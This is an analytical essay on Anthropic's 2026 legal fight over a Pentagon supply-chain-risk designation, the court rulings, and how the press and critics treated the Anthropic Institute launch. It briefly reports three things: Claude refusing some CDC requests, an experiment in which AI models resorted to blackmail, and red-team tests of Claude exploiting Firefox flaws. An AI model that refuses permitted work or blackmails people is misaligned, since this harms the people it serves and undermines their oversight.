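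The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This was its strongest example of Anthropic's safeguards interfering with public work. But the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

Joel Thayer, a fellow at the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), the day after Lin's decision. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a better argument than the one about sabotage because it does not depend on the claim that Anthropic was plotting. It is also an argument for choosing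 another supplier, which Lin had said all along the Pentagon could do.

#### What Lin ordered

Lin held that Hegseth had misused section 3252, which she read as covering covert attacks, not open disagreement over contract terms. He had also skipped the law's safeguards. He told Congress that no milder measure would work but didn't discuss any, and he relied on Michael's risk assessment although Pentagon rules require one from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic. Lin also ruled that the government had violated due process by not giving the company notice and a chance to respond.

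Lin set aside the designation, granted a permanent injunction and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action or had not taken part.

### The Washington case

The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the FASCSA designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints part of the order, in which Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for the designation. Lin had thought the losses threatened to cripple Anthropic, but the panel saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against having judges manage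 the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict.

At the argument on May 19, Katsas and Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Henderson openly criticized Hegseth's decision. On June 3, while the judges were still considering the case, the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation. Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court joined the two petitions.

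Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Thayer's was the only outside brief on the docket supporting the Pentagon.

#### The decision of September 25

The Pentagon won 2–1. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. The news site Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion at length in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

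Katsas reasoned that FASCSA applies to any person who may manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic objected that it had no back door or remote off switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. He also thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

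Henderson argued in dissent that the majority had read the word "manipulate" out of context. The statute lists it alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as requiring deliberate subversion and deceit. On her reading, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

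Henderson seems to have the better reading of "manipulate," since the word naturally suggests a hostile act when it appears in a list of hostile acts. Katsas has a stronger point about the technology, because a military that depends on a model also depends on the choices its maker will build into the next one, however honest the maker may be. It is much less clear whether Congress had that kind of dependence in mind in 2018.

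The two courts also differed on procedure. Katsas held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to give notice after the exclusion. He added that any mistake under the statute was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. Lin had found no urgency, and she refused to assume that Hegseth would have ignored a better explanation of how Claude works. The September decision did not overturn Lin's. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under section 3252, because that law has a narrower definition.

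#### The removal of Claude

In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from military systems within 180 days, or by the start of September. Lin's injunction did not block the removal, because the FASCSA designation stayed in force and she had left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. By early October, before the courts had finished, the Pentagon was saying that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in the Maven system.

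Anthropic had lost its military business despite winning in San Francisco. Lin's ruling protects its access to the rest of the government and to defense contractors' civilian work, which made up much of the business it feared losing.

#### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling, though Katsas's remark about the different definitions makes a conflict harder to show.

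The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors could no longer tell what might make them a supply chain risk. This is a practical concern because many contractors place conditions on how customers use their products.

The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the other judges could adopt the argument in Henderson's dissent. Bot Mutiny's October comparison of the two decisions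 mentioned no government appeal of Lin's August ruling, but it cited a prediction by WIRED that both could face years of appeals.

### The Institute and the argument over speech

Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but they disagreed about whether the government had punished the company for it. Lin found that it had. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting "greater governmental regulation of AI technology".

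The Institute, which Anthropic set up to speak publicly about AI, was not part of the dispute before the two courts. Michael wrote his memorandum nine days before the launch and Hegseth sent the designation letters a week before it, so the government cannot have been punishing Anthropic for a body the company had not yet announced.

The judges were also describing different kinds of speech. Katsas was answering Amodei's theory, put forward in an internal message that leaked in March, that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's views on regulation. The contract's history counts against that theory, because Anthropic had held those views for years while the Pentagon gave it clearances and work. Lin focused mainly on the public quarrel over the red lines in January and February, and her evidence about that is much better.

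The Institute's work looks more like the speech that the Pentagon had tolerated. Describing the company before the dispute, Lin noted that it "regularly publishes research on the societal impacts" of language models. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which does such research, is now part of the Institute. If Lin is right about what angered the government, studies of jobs and AI progress were not the cause, and publishing more of them would have been an unlikely way to continue the dispute.

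The legal test for Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting discouraged speech is whether the government's conduct would silence an ordinary person, so Anthropic could pass it while still speaking publicly. The government did not dispute that part of the test. It did argue that the company "continues to speak freely", and the new institute, devoted to public reporting, would have been an obvious example.

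The emails between Amodei and Michael that Lin describes begin on December 4, 2025, and she found the private talks respectful throughout. If Clark was considering a new role in November, as he says, the disagreement was still private and polite, so there was no public dispute for an institute to respond to.

Anthropic also could not have designed the launch as a reply to the Pentagon's written reasons. It learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after suing, and Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received the formal FASCSA determination on March 19, eight days after the launch. It did know what Trump and Hegseth had posted on February 27, and those posts were hostile enough to provoke a response on their own.

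Sarah Heck, who took over the Public Policy team from Clark, is the closest personal link between the lawsuits and the announcement. She attended the February 24 meeting with Hegseth, and Lin relied on her undisputed account of it. In describing that meeting, Lin calls her Anthropic's "Head of Policy". If Heck already had that job, the company had arranged Clark's replacement before it received the ultimatum. But Lin was writing in August and may have used the title Heck held by then.

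## How news outlets reported the launch

Anthropic's launch post did not mention the Pentagon, and the court papers contain almost nothing about the Institute. Readers who connected the launch with the dispute probably did so because they saw a report that mentioned both or remembered Monday's lawsuits. But reporters made the connection less prominently than The Verge's widely copied headline suggests. Of nine original reports of the launch, only two mentioned the dispute in the headline, and none claimed that the dispute had led Anthropic to create the Institute.

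The Verge and Engadget mentioned Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in their headlines. CIO's *Anthropic announces think tank to examine AI's effect on economy and society* (2026), written for people who manage corporate technology, had a neutral headline but opened with the dispute. Axios alluded to it in its last line. The Decoder mentioned it only in the last paragraph, as did Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society*. Ekpotu's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* (2026), on the business technology site eWeek, covered the launch at length but included the dispute only in a link to another story at the end. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic announces Anthropic Institute to study AI risks and impact on society* (2026)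 did not mention it.

In the table, a report counts as having asked Anthropic about the dispute only if the article mentions such a question.

| Report | Dispute in headline | Dispute in first paragraph | Wording that connects it with the launch | Asked Anthropic about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field, The Verge | Yes | Yes | "Amid"; "just days after" | Yes |
| Engadget | Yes | Yes | "While"; "just a couple of days after" | No |
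| CIO | No | Yes | "Fresh from battling"; timing "probably coincidental" | No |
| Axios | No | No | "Under intense scrutiny" | No |
| The Decoder | No | No | "Comes at a turbulent time" | No |
| Help Net Security | No | No | None; reports the dispute separately | No |
| Ekpotu, eWeek | No | No | None; link to another story | No |
| SiliconANGLE | No | No | No mention | No |
| Business Today | No | No | No mention | No |
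| **Total** | **2 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **None claims that the dispute caused the launch** | **1 of 9** |

Seven of the nine reports date from March 11 to 13. The reports from The Decoder and Help Net Security are undated, but they probably appeared within about two weeks of the launch, since they mention the lawsuit but not the March 26 injunction.

Nine reports, mostly from technology and trade publications, are a poor guide to the press as a whole, and a different nine could give different totals. Three more Indian outlets mentioned the Pentagon dispute in their headlines: India Today in *Anthropic opens AI institute after Pentagon ban* (2026), as listed by the news tracker Ground News; Inshorts in *Anthropic launches 'Anthropic Institute' to study AI risks amid Pentagon dispute*; and The Mainstream in *Anthropic launches research institute amid Pentagon AI conflict* (2026). Adding them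 would raise the count of such headlines from two of nine to five of twelve.

The connecting words "amid" and "while" mean only that two things happened at the same time. "After" also gives their order, which is correct here because Trump and Hegseth had acted 12 days before the launch. None of these words means that one event caused the other, but a reader can easily infer a cause from a headline, which has no room for other explanations.

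### The Verge's report

Field began with the "weekslong conflict with the Pentagon" and wrote that Anthropic was "shaking up its C-suite and research initiatives", which makes the launch look like part of an upheaval. Field later reported Clark's statement that the Institute had been in the works for a while, and started the next sentence with "But the timing". The wording raises some doubt about Clark's account without disputing it.

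Field then asked Clark about the dispute, which none of the other eight reports shows its writer doing. Clark's answers are still the main public evidence on the timing and the research agenda. Field's questions suggest that the reporter considered the lawsuits relevant to the launch.

Anthropic had said in its court filings that it had earned more than $5 billion in commercial revenue to date and spent $10 billion on training and running its models. It was also reportedly planning to go public that year. The dispute led Field to ask whether the company worried about putting more into long-term research when it was very likely to lose some of its income. Clark said he had "no concerns", which The Verge quoted in its subheading.

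He explained to Field that "people tend to buy trust" and that much of the Institute's output would be research that helps businesses trust Anthropic. He said the company had always considered its investment in safety "not a cost center but a profit center".

Clark was thus saying on launch day that the Institute would be good for business. He described this as a long-held view, so it doesn't show that the Institute was a response to the Pentagon. But trust mattered more than usual to Anthropic that week, because dozens of customers were asking whether they could keep using its products. The other launch reports did not mention that Clark saw a commercial benefit.

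Only about a third of the article's paragraphs concern the dispute or what it might cost. Field noted that many technology companies favor transparency until it hurts them, and asked what would happen if the Institute's research made Anthropic look bad. Clark replied that the founders had "similar values" about public disclosure and that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which may pursue goals other than profit. He said he and Amodei had agreed the week before that transparency was important even if it caused public relations problems.

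That conversation probably took place in the same week that Anthropic received the designation letters, so the two founders were settling questions about openness at the height of the dispute. The date doesn't connect the subject to the Pentagon, because they would naturally discuss openness shortly before launching an institute devoted to it.

Field also learned that Anthropic had not reserved a fixed share of its computing power for the Institute. Apart from what it needs to train its most advanced models, the company allocates computing power weekly according to "what seems most important". Clark expected no conflicts with commercial products. He described plans to study emotional dependence on AI, partly by having Anthropic's AI interview users about their experiences. He compared the subject to social media, which affected people well beyond the platforms themselves.

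The headline mentioned only that Anthropic was starting a think tank and fighting the Pentagon, but the full article gave a fairly full picture of the Institute, including Clark's denial that the dispute had directly changed its agenda.

### Axios and the midterm elections

Axios reported the same day that Anthropic was expanding in Washington "ahead of the midterms", the congressional elections in November. It gave AI companies' heavy spending to influence policy as the wider reason. The headline was about neither the Institute nor the Pentagon, and the Institute came up about halfway through the story, as Clark's new job.

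The Axios story was largely about what Anthropic wanted from Congress. A spokesperson named several of the priorities in the launch post and added a "clear" federal framework for AI regulation. Heck warned that "the window to get policy right is closing". At the end, the story described the company as "under intense scrutiny from the Trump administration". It did not explain the scrutiny or mention that the government had blacklisted Anthropic and that Anthropic had sued.

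Axios based its story on "company plans" that Anthropic had shared with it, which may partly explain why the story focused on the midterms. A company briefing a reporter about its new office is unlikely to suggest its lawsuit as context. But Axios's earlier coverage better explains the focus. It had been following the expansion since September, when it reported that Clark expected the effects of AI to be a huge issue in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election. Axios therefore already had an election angle before March and didn't need to invent one to avoid mentioning the Pentagon.

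Lobbying records also support the idea that the whole industry was expanding its presence in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of the year and OpenAI spent $1 million, a record for each. Anthropic may have spent some of that money on the Pentagon dispute, but OpenAI, which the government had not blacklisted, also set a record.

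Axios therefore offered the better explanation for the Washington office, but its explanation is much less helpful for the Institute. Neither the midterms nor the Pentagon dispute is an obvious reason to hire an economist to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Someone who read only Axios could have mistaken the Institute for another part of a lobbying campaign, even though Anthropic had put its lobbying in a separate team.

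Engadget combined the two angles. It took the news of the policy team's growth from Axios, but its headline contrasted the new office with the court fight and left the Institute to the line below. The contrast works well in a headline because Anthropic was moving into the capital while suing the government based there. Engadget remarked that the company might first have to find a way to be "re-accepted by the US government". It did not interview anyone or suggest that the lawsuit had prompted the expansion.

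### Reports that gave the dispute little space

CIO gave its report a neutral headline but devoted about half of the article to the blacklisting, because its readers buy software and might have been wondering whether to keep buying Claude. It quoted Andrew Gamino-Cheong, chief technology officer of Trustible, which sells tools for managing AI risks. He thought Microsoft's public opposition to the blanket ban would matter, and that many startups would now hesitate to work with the federal government. He also expected Anthropic's emphasis on safety to appeal to private companies.

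Of the nine outlets, only CIO said outright whether the dispute and the launch were connected. It called the timing "probably coincidental" but "the perfect moment" for Anthropic to remind people that it sees itself as more ethical than its rivals. CIO gave no evidence that the timing was coincidental and did not report asking Anthropic about it.

On the site Blockchain News, Hisokawa (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Tackle AI's Societal Disruption*, attributed the launch's timing to Anthropic's belief that transformative AI was arriving faster than most people expected. Hisokawa's statement that "the timing isn't coincidental" seems to contradict CIO, but it is not evidence of a Pentagon motive.

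Ekpotu suggested a different cause in eWeek. Under the heading "Why now?", Ekpotu quoted Anthropic's statements about the speed of AI progress, then noted that the company had warned the White House about AI security and that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, had resigned a few weeks earlier, warning that "the world is in peril". Ekpotu wrote that the Institute "seems to be a response to that". This theory has much the same weakness as the Pentagon one. If Clark had been considering such a role since November, a resignation in the weeks before the launch came too late to give him the idea. So much happens to a large AI company in a month that a writer can easily find a plausible trigger.

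SiliconANGLE did not mention the dispute, so its readers would not have learned why Anthropic might have especially welcomed good publicity that week. It described the work of the Institute's teams in more detail than Engadget did. The Frontier Red Team had used Claude to search the Firefox web browser's code for security flaws, then tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them by itself. Societal Impacts had published a study in February of when and why workers let AI agents carry out tasks without supervision. Economic Research produces the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the business activities that customers automate with Claude. SiliconANGLE's writer did more than paraphrase Anthropic's launch post, which includes none of these details.

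Business Today stayed closer to Anthropic's post. It tied the announcement to the company's prediction of major breakthroughs within two years, which is the reason Anthropic gave, and left out the dispute with the Pentagon. The omission may not have been a deliberate attempt to protect Anthropic, since writers who work mainly from a company's announcement tend to adopt its emphasis.

The two reports that ended with a paragraph on the dispute described it quite differently. Help Net Security wrote that the government had "suspended the use of its AI tools", which sounds almost routine. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had sued 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President. Neither explained that the dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so readers could not tell from either paragraph whether it was related to the Institute's subject.

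### Copies of The Verge's report

A search for the launch would have found many more than two headlines mentioning the Pentagon, and several of them lead back to Field's article. AIChief's *Anthropic launches think tank amid Pentagon blacklist battle* is a paraphrase that credits The Verge. WireByte's *Anthropic Launches AI Think Tank Amid Pentagon Dispute* (2026) and The Daily Perspective's *Anthropic's Strategic Retrenchment Amid Pentagon Crisis* (2026) both used The Verge's image. The aggregator Feedbagel published a summary under Field's name with a new title, *Anthropic Launches Internal Think Tank Amid Pentagon Conflict and C-Suite Changes*.

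A fifth article, *Anthropic's Strategic Gambit* (2026), appears to be another rewrite. Counting all five as separate reports would raise the share of headlines that mention the dispute from two in nine to seven in fourteen, but it would count one editorial decision at The Verge six times, since the five articles contain no new reporting.

Some of the outlets that rewrote the story also made the link between the launch and the dispute sound stronger. Field wrote that the launch came "amid" the conflict, while WireByte wrote that "this move follows" the blacklist and the lawsuit, which is true but sounds more like a reaction. The Daily Perspective called the launch a "strategic retrenchment", a strange description of a company that was hiring researchers, expanding its policy team and opening an office. *Anthropic's Strategic Gambit* went furthest, with a headline that described a think tank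 as Anthropic's "answer to Pentagon blacklist pressure".

That last headline makes the causal claim that none of the nine original reports made. There is little reason to trust it, because the article refers to the "potential blacklisting" of Claude when the government had already acted. It also calls the Institute a "policy think tank", which confuses its work with that of the Public Policy team.

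Websites copied the calmer versions too. Two cryptocurrency news services picked up the Axios story and kept the midterm elections as the reason for the expansion. ChainCatcher's *Anthropic will open a permanent office in Washington* (2026) credited Axios, while Coinlive credited another service, BlockBeats. On March 16, two education technology magazines published the same article about the Institute's research, THE Journal as *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) and Campus Technology as *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026).

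Even the nine original reports are not fully independent. Engadget relied on Axios for the size of the policy team, and The Decoder listed The Verge as a source and repeated Clark's "no concerns" quote. But both outlets added facts or chose their own emphasis, so it is reasonable to count their framing as their own.

Aggregators can also change a report's framing by putting it under a different headline. Ground News grouped a German article from The Decoder, whose own headline is about researching AI risks, under India Today's headline about the Pentagon ban. The newsletter Ben's Bites played down the dispute by posting Field's opening sentence under the title *Anthropic debuts Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank*.

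A tally of how journalists judged the story should count an article and its copies once, but each copy can reach new readers. A site that rewrites a Verge article for 10,000 people exposes them all to its framing. Estimating that exposure would require audience figures for each site, which a list of headlines doesn't include.

The headlines also don't show what readers concluded. Some readers probably took "amid" as a hint about motive, and others as a reminder of which AI company the article was about. Times of AI opened its report by noting that Anthropic had been "trending all over the news lately", which is probably why many editors mentioned the Pentagon. A researcher could measure the effect of the framing, at least on people who read to the end, by giving The Verge's report to one group and SiliconANGLE's to a similar group, then comparing what each group said the Institute was for.

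### Whether the policy team had already tripled

Field wrote that the Public Policy team "tripled in size in 2025, per Anthropic", while Axios wrote that Anthropic "is tripling its policy team". If the growth happened in 2025, it could not have been a response to the blacklisting, which came later.

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it was "growing" the team but gave no figure, so both reporters must have got the number elsewhere.

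Both reports could be correct if a team of ten at the start of 2025 grew to 30 by the end of the year and is now heading for 90. Anthropic was growing fast enough for that. But a ninefold increase would have impressed reporters more than a threefold one, and neither outlet mentioned it. More likely, both reports describe the same tripling, and somebody at Anthropic or one of the outlets got the tense wrong.

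Field's version is somewhat more credible because it gives a year and a source for the figure. Axios may have been describing growth already under way, or may have reported a past increase as a current one when condensing the plans. A dated count of the team's staff would show which version is right.

The number of websites that carried each version doesn't show which is correct, because some sites repeated other outlets' reports. ChainCatcher copied Axios but changed "is tripling" to "will triple", which put all of the growth in the future. AIChief repeated Field's version. The Daily Perspective published both versions on March 11. Its article on "strategic retrenchment" said that Anthropic was tripling the team, while *Anthropic Expands DC Footprint Amid Pentagon Standoff* (2026) said that the team had tripled in 2025.

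### An earlier launch for comparison

In 2025, Anthropic started the Economic Futures Program to study how AI affects work and the economy. When announcing it, Anthropic argued that policymakers needed research that "keeps pace with AI's development", and that society could still decide how to respond. It later made a similar case for the Institute, so coverage of the program gives some idea of how reporters treat such a launch when there is no Pentagon lawsuit.

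*Anthropic launches program to track fallout from AI*, a personal page at Bucknell University, quotes a news report on the program. The reporter linked the program to Amodei's prediction that May that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to as much as 20% within one to five years. The page's author called the program a conflict of interest.

The reporter in 2025 apparently did what Field did in 2026 and paired a new research program with the most striking recent news about the company. One report can't establish a habit, but it suggests that the Institute would have shared its headlines with other news even if the Pentagon had not blacklisted Anthropic. Amodei's forecast was about jobs, which the 2025 program was going to study. The Pentagon dispute, however, was about surveillance and weapons, and most of the reports that mentioned it alongside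 the Institute did not explain how the two were related.

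## How commentators judged the Institute's motives and independence

Few people outside Anthropic seem to have published a signed opinion about the Institute itself. Critics have written a great deal about the company, accusing it of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get the laws it wants, or of using safety as marketing. If they are right, much of their criticism applies to the Institute too. But most of them were writing about something else, and some wrote before the Institute existed.

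Anthropic says the Institute does public-interest research that only insiders can do. A skeptic could instead see it as a way to defend the company's reputation, gain political influence, or respond to questions raised by the Pentagon dispute. The only people who firmly supported one of these explanations while clearly talking about the Institute work for Anthropic, and they supported the company's explanation.

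### Research by insiders

In its May research agenda, Anthropic argued that studying AI's effects on society requires close contact with the most advanced systems, as it had long argued about safety research. With that access, the Institute can study how customers use Claude and how the work of Anthropic's own engineers is changing. The company promised to publish more detailed usage data more often, and to try to warn the public early of major disruption to jobs.

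If this is the Institute's purpose, it should publish facts that outsiders could not have collected, including some that Anthropic would rather not see published. Readers can check its later publications for such facts.

The best reply is that outsiders can't tell what an insider has left out. Nobody outside Anthropic can download Claude's conversations to check a study of them, as an economist can with government employment figures. Three weeks before the launch, RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) complained that people had to accept "assertions from a non-public company that it surely knows best".

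Anthropic has partly answered this complaint. It promised to share data and tools with other researchers, and the agenda includes the question of how people outside the big AI companies could study real-world use themselves. Anthropic also offers four-month fellowships for work on the agenda's questions. Fellows may bring a different point of view, but Anthropic pays them and the Institute's staff mentor them.

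### A defense of the company's reputation

Nobody seems to have argued under their own name that Anthropic created the Institute to repair its image after the blacklisting. The best evidence for that motive came from Clark, who told Field that "people tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic saw safety research as a "profit center". CIO came closest to making the argument when it called the launch's timing perfect but probably coincidental.

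Critics questioned the company's commitment to safety. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf as saying that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself because the veneer no longer served its interests. In November, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had signed a public statement criticizing the gap between Anthropic's "safety" branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI.

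These two criticisms don't fit together very well. Khlaaf thought Anthropic was giving up its safety image, while the Center for AI Safety complained that the company was still trading on it. A well-publicized institute for studying AI risks fits the second complaint better.

An institute that existed to protect Anthropic's reputation would promote flattering or harmless results and keep quiet about anything that might reduce sales. Any research group wants people to read its work, so Anthropic's statement in the launch post that it was hiring analysts to "broadcast our work to the world" doesn't show that the Institute existed to protect the company's reputation.

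The strongest point in Anthropic's favor is that warnings about lost jobs and uncontrollable AI are an odd way to advertise. In August, the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's low opinion of AI, which he worried was making business difficult for AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei replied that the industry faced "a crisis of trust" that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not solve. Baker wants AI companies to look good, so his complaint is useful evidence that Anthropic's warnings are not obviously good publicity.

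The warnings could still be good publicity for Anthropic. A warning can hurt the whole industry but help the company that gives it, if customers conclude that this company is the careful one. Clark's remark about trust suggests that Anthropic expects a benefit of this kind.

A commercial motive doesn't make the research dishonest, and Anthropic has sometimes acted on its principles even when doing so hurt the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, credited it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) with "bold stands" and with making substantial sacrifices to do things he appreciated, but also called some of its conduct "deeply disappointing".

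### Political influence and the Sacks charge

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was responding to a post by Clark.

Sacks attacked Clark, the Institute's future head, almost five months before the launch, so he cannot have been talking about the Institute. Clark says he began thinking about a role like this in November, the following month. The timing therefore fits the quarrel with Sacks better than the lawsuits, but nothing else connects the quarrel with Clark's decision.

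Sacks's theory of regulatory capture was that Anthropic frightens people about AI so that governments pass strict rules, which Anthropic can afford to follow but its smaller competitors can't. The rules then protect the company they were supposed to restrain. This differs a little from the usual meaning of the term, in which an industry gains control of the agency that supervises it. RealClearMarkets made Sacks's argument too, writing in February that for a company of Anthropic's value, strict regulation "seems less a brake than a moat".

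Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) responded at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He noted that California's SB 53, a transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also wrote that the company preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate also rejected the ban, 99–1.

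The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 would crush startups. Amodei also argued that Anthropic would be foolish to harm startups because it sells to tens of thousands of them. That argument is weaker because those customers use Claude or build products on it, while Sacks's theory is mainly about companies that want to compete with Claude.

Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides. Sacks and some of his White House colleagues came from wealthy technology circles with their own interest in the rules, and Anthropic was expressing "appropriate fear" of AI while raising and spending billions to build it. Neither point shows whether a particular law is good.

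Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the White House. In the post that answered Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks then objected that a federal AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them, but conceded that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. Sacks is right to worry about this advantage, and exempting small companies is the obvious remedy.

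*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from before the launch, made nearly the opposite accusation, that Clark had falsely claimed RAISE, a New York AI safety bill, would harm small companies. If he did say that, he was objecting to a regulation on the same grounds as Sacks, which fits badly with the theory that Anthropic wants strict rules to shut out competitors. The accusation may still give people reason to doubt Clark's statements about policy.

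If the Institute is an instrument of political influence, it would probably keep finding dangers that call for the laws Anthropic already wants, and the Public Policy team would probably use those findings in its lobbying. Anthropic has done research with politicians in mind before. Five days after the launch, Willison (2026) quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who said the point of a well-known experiment in which AI models resorted to blackmail was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". A vivid result can still be accurate, and the alignment-science team is not one of the three that formed the Institute.

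The Institute's agenda includes the question of whether AI companies, working with government, could control how fast AI spreads through each part of the economy, much as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. This would probably alarm Sacks, because a group of leading companies with that power could badly harm their competitors. But the agenda also leaves open whether using such controls would clearly benefit the public, which a pure lobbying campaign would be less likely to do.

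Anthropic already has a Public Policy team for lobbying, so it could argue that it has no need to disguise lobbying as research. That is not very reassuring, because politicians may take a study more seriously when it doesn't come from a lobbyist.

### A response to questions the dispute had raised

No identifiable person has offered this explanation. Clark came closest when he said the dispute had shown how much people wanted a national conversation about AI, but he also said it had not directly changed the research agenda. The rewritten article whose headline called the think tank an "answer" to the blacklisting gave no evidence for that claim.

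On the Brookings podcast *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*, Stephanie Pell called the dispute "a terrible way to make public policy" because a chief executive and a government department were fighting over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and might settle both issues, at least for a while. If Pell is right, the public needed a better way to debate these issues, and an institute with inside knowledge might help, though she did not propose or describe one.

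We would then expect the Institute to study surveillance and military AI. Only three of the 35 topics on its agenda concern these subjects: whether AI will make surveillance cheaper or more effective, how to detect the use of AI for repression, and whether AI in military command systems favors the attacker. None of the 35 covers whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its model, which was the main question in the dispute.

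This is the only explanation that depends entirely on the dispute with the Pentagon. The argument about reputation depends on it only in its narrower version, that Anthropic chose March to look good during its lawsuits. Sacks made his accusation before the public fight over the red lines, and the Center for AI Safety objected to Anthropic's work on self-improving AI.

Critics could have said almost all the same things about Anthropic's motives if the Pentagon had accepted the red lines in February. They could also have objected that the Institute was studying surveillance while its parent company sold AI to the military.

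### Money, computing power and unflattering results

The Institute has a conflict of interest regardless of the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic funds it and it studies Anthropic's products. SiliconANGLE called it a "business unit", which is less flattering than "think tank" but more accurate about its position in the company.

Clark's own position makes the problem harder. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. Clark, who is a co-founder and heads the Institute, will therefore share control of the company he is supposed to report on candidly. This probably protects the Institute from an impatient manager, but it does little to protect its findings from the founders' shared interests.

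The table sorts what Clark and Anthropic have said about independence into rules and assurances.

| Subject | What Clark or Anthropic said | Rule or assurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Clark has "no concerns" | Assurance, with no stated budget |
| Computing power | Anthropic allots it weekly by "what seems most important" | Company practice, with no share set aside |
| Unflattering results | The founders have "similar values"; Clark and Amodei agree on transparency | Assurance, with no stated publication rule |
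| Public benefit status | Anthropic may pursue aims other than profit | Binding law, which doesn't require it to publish research |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Institute's work will inform the trustees | The Trust's power over the board is a rule; its use of the research is an expectation |

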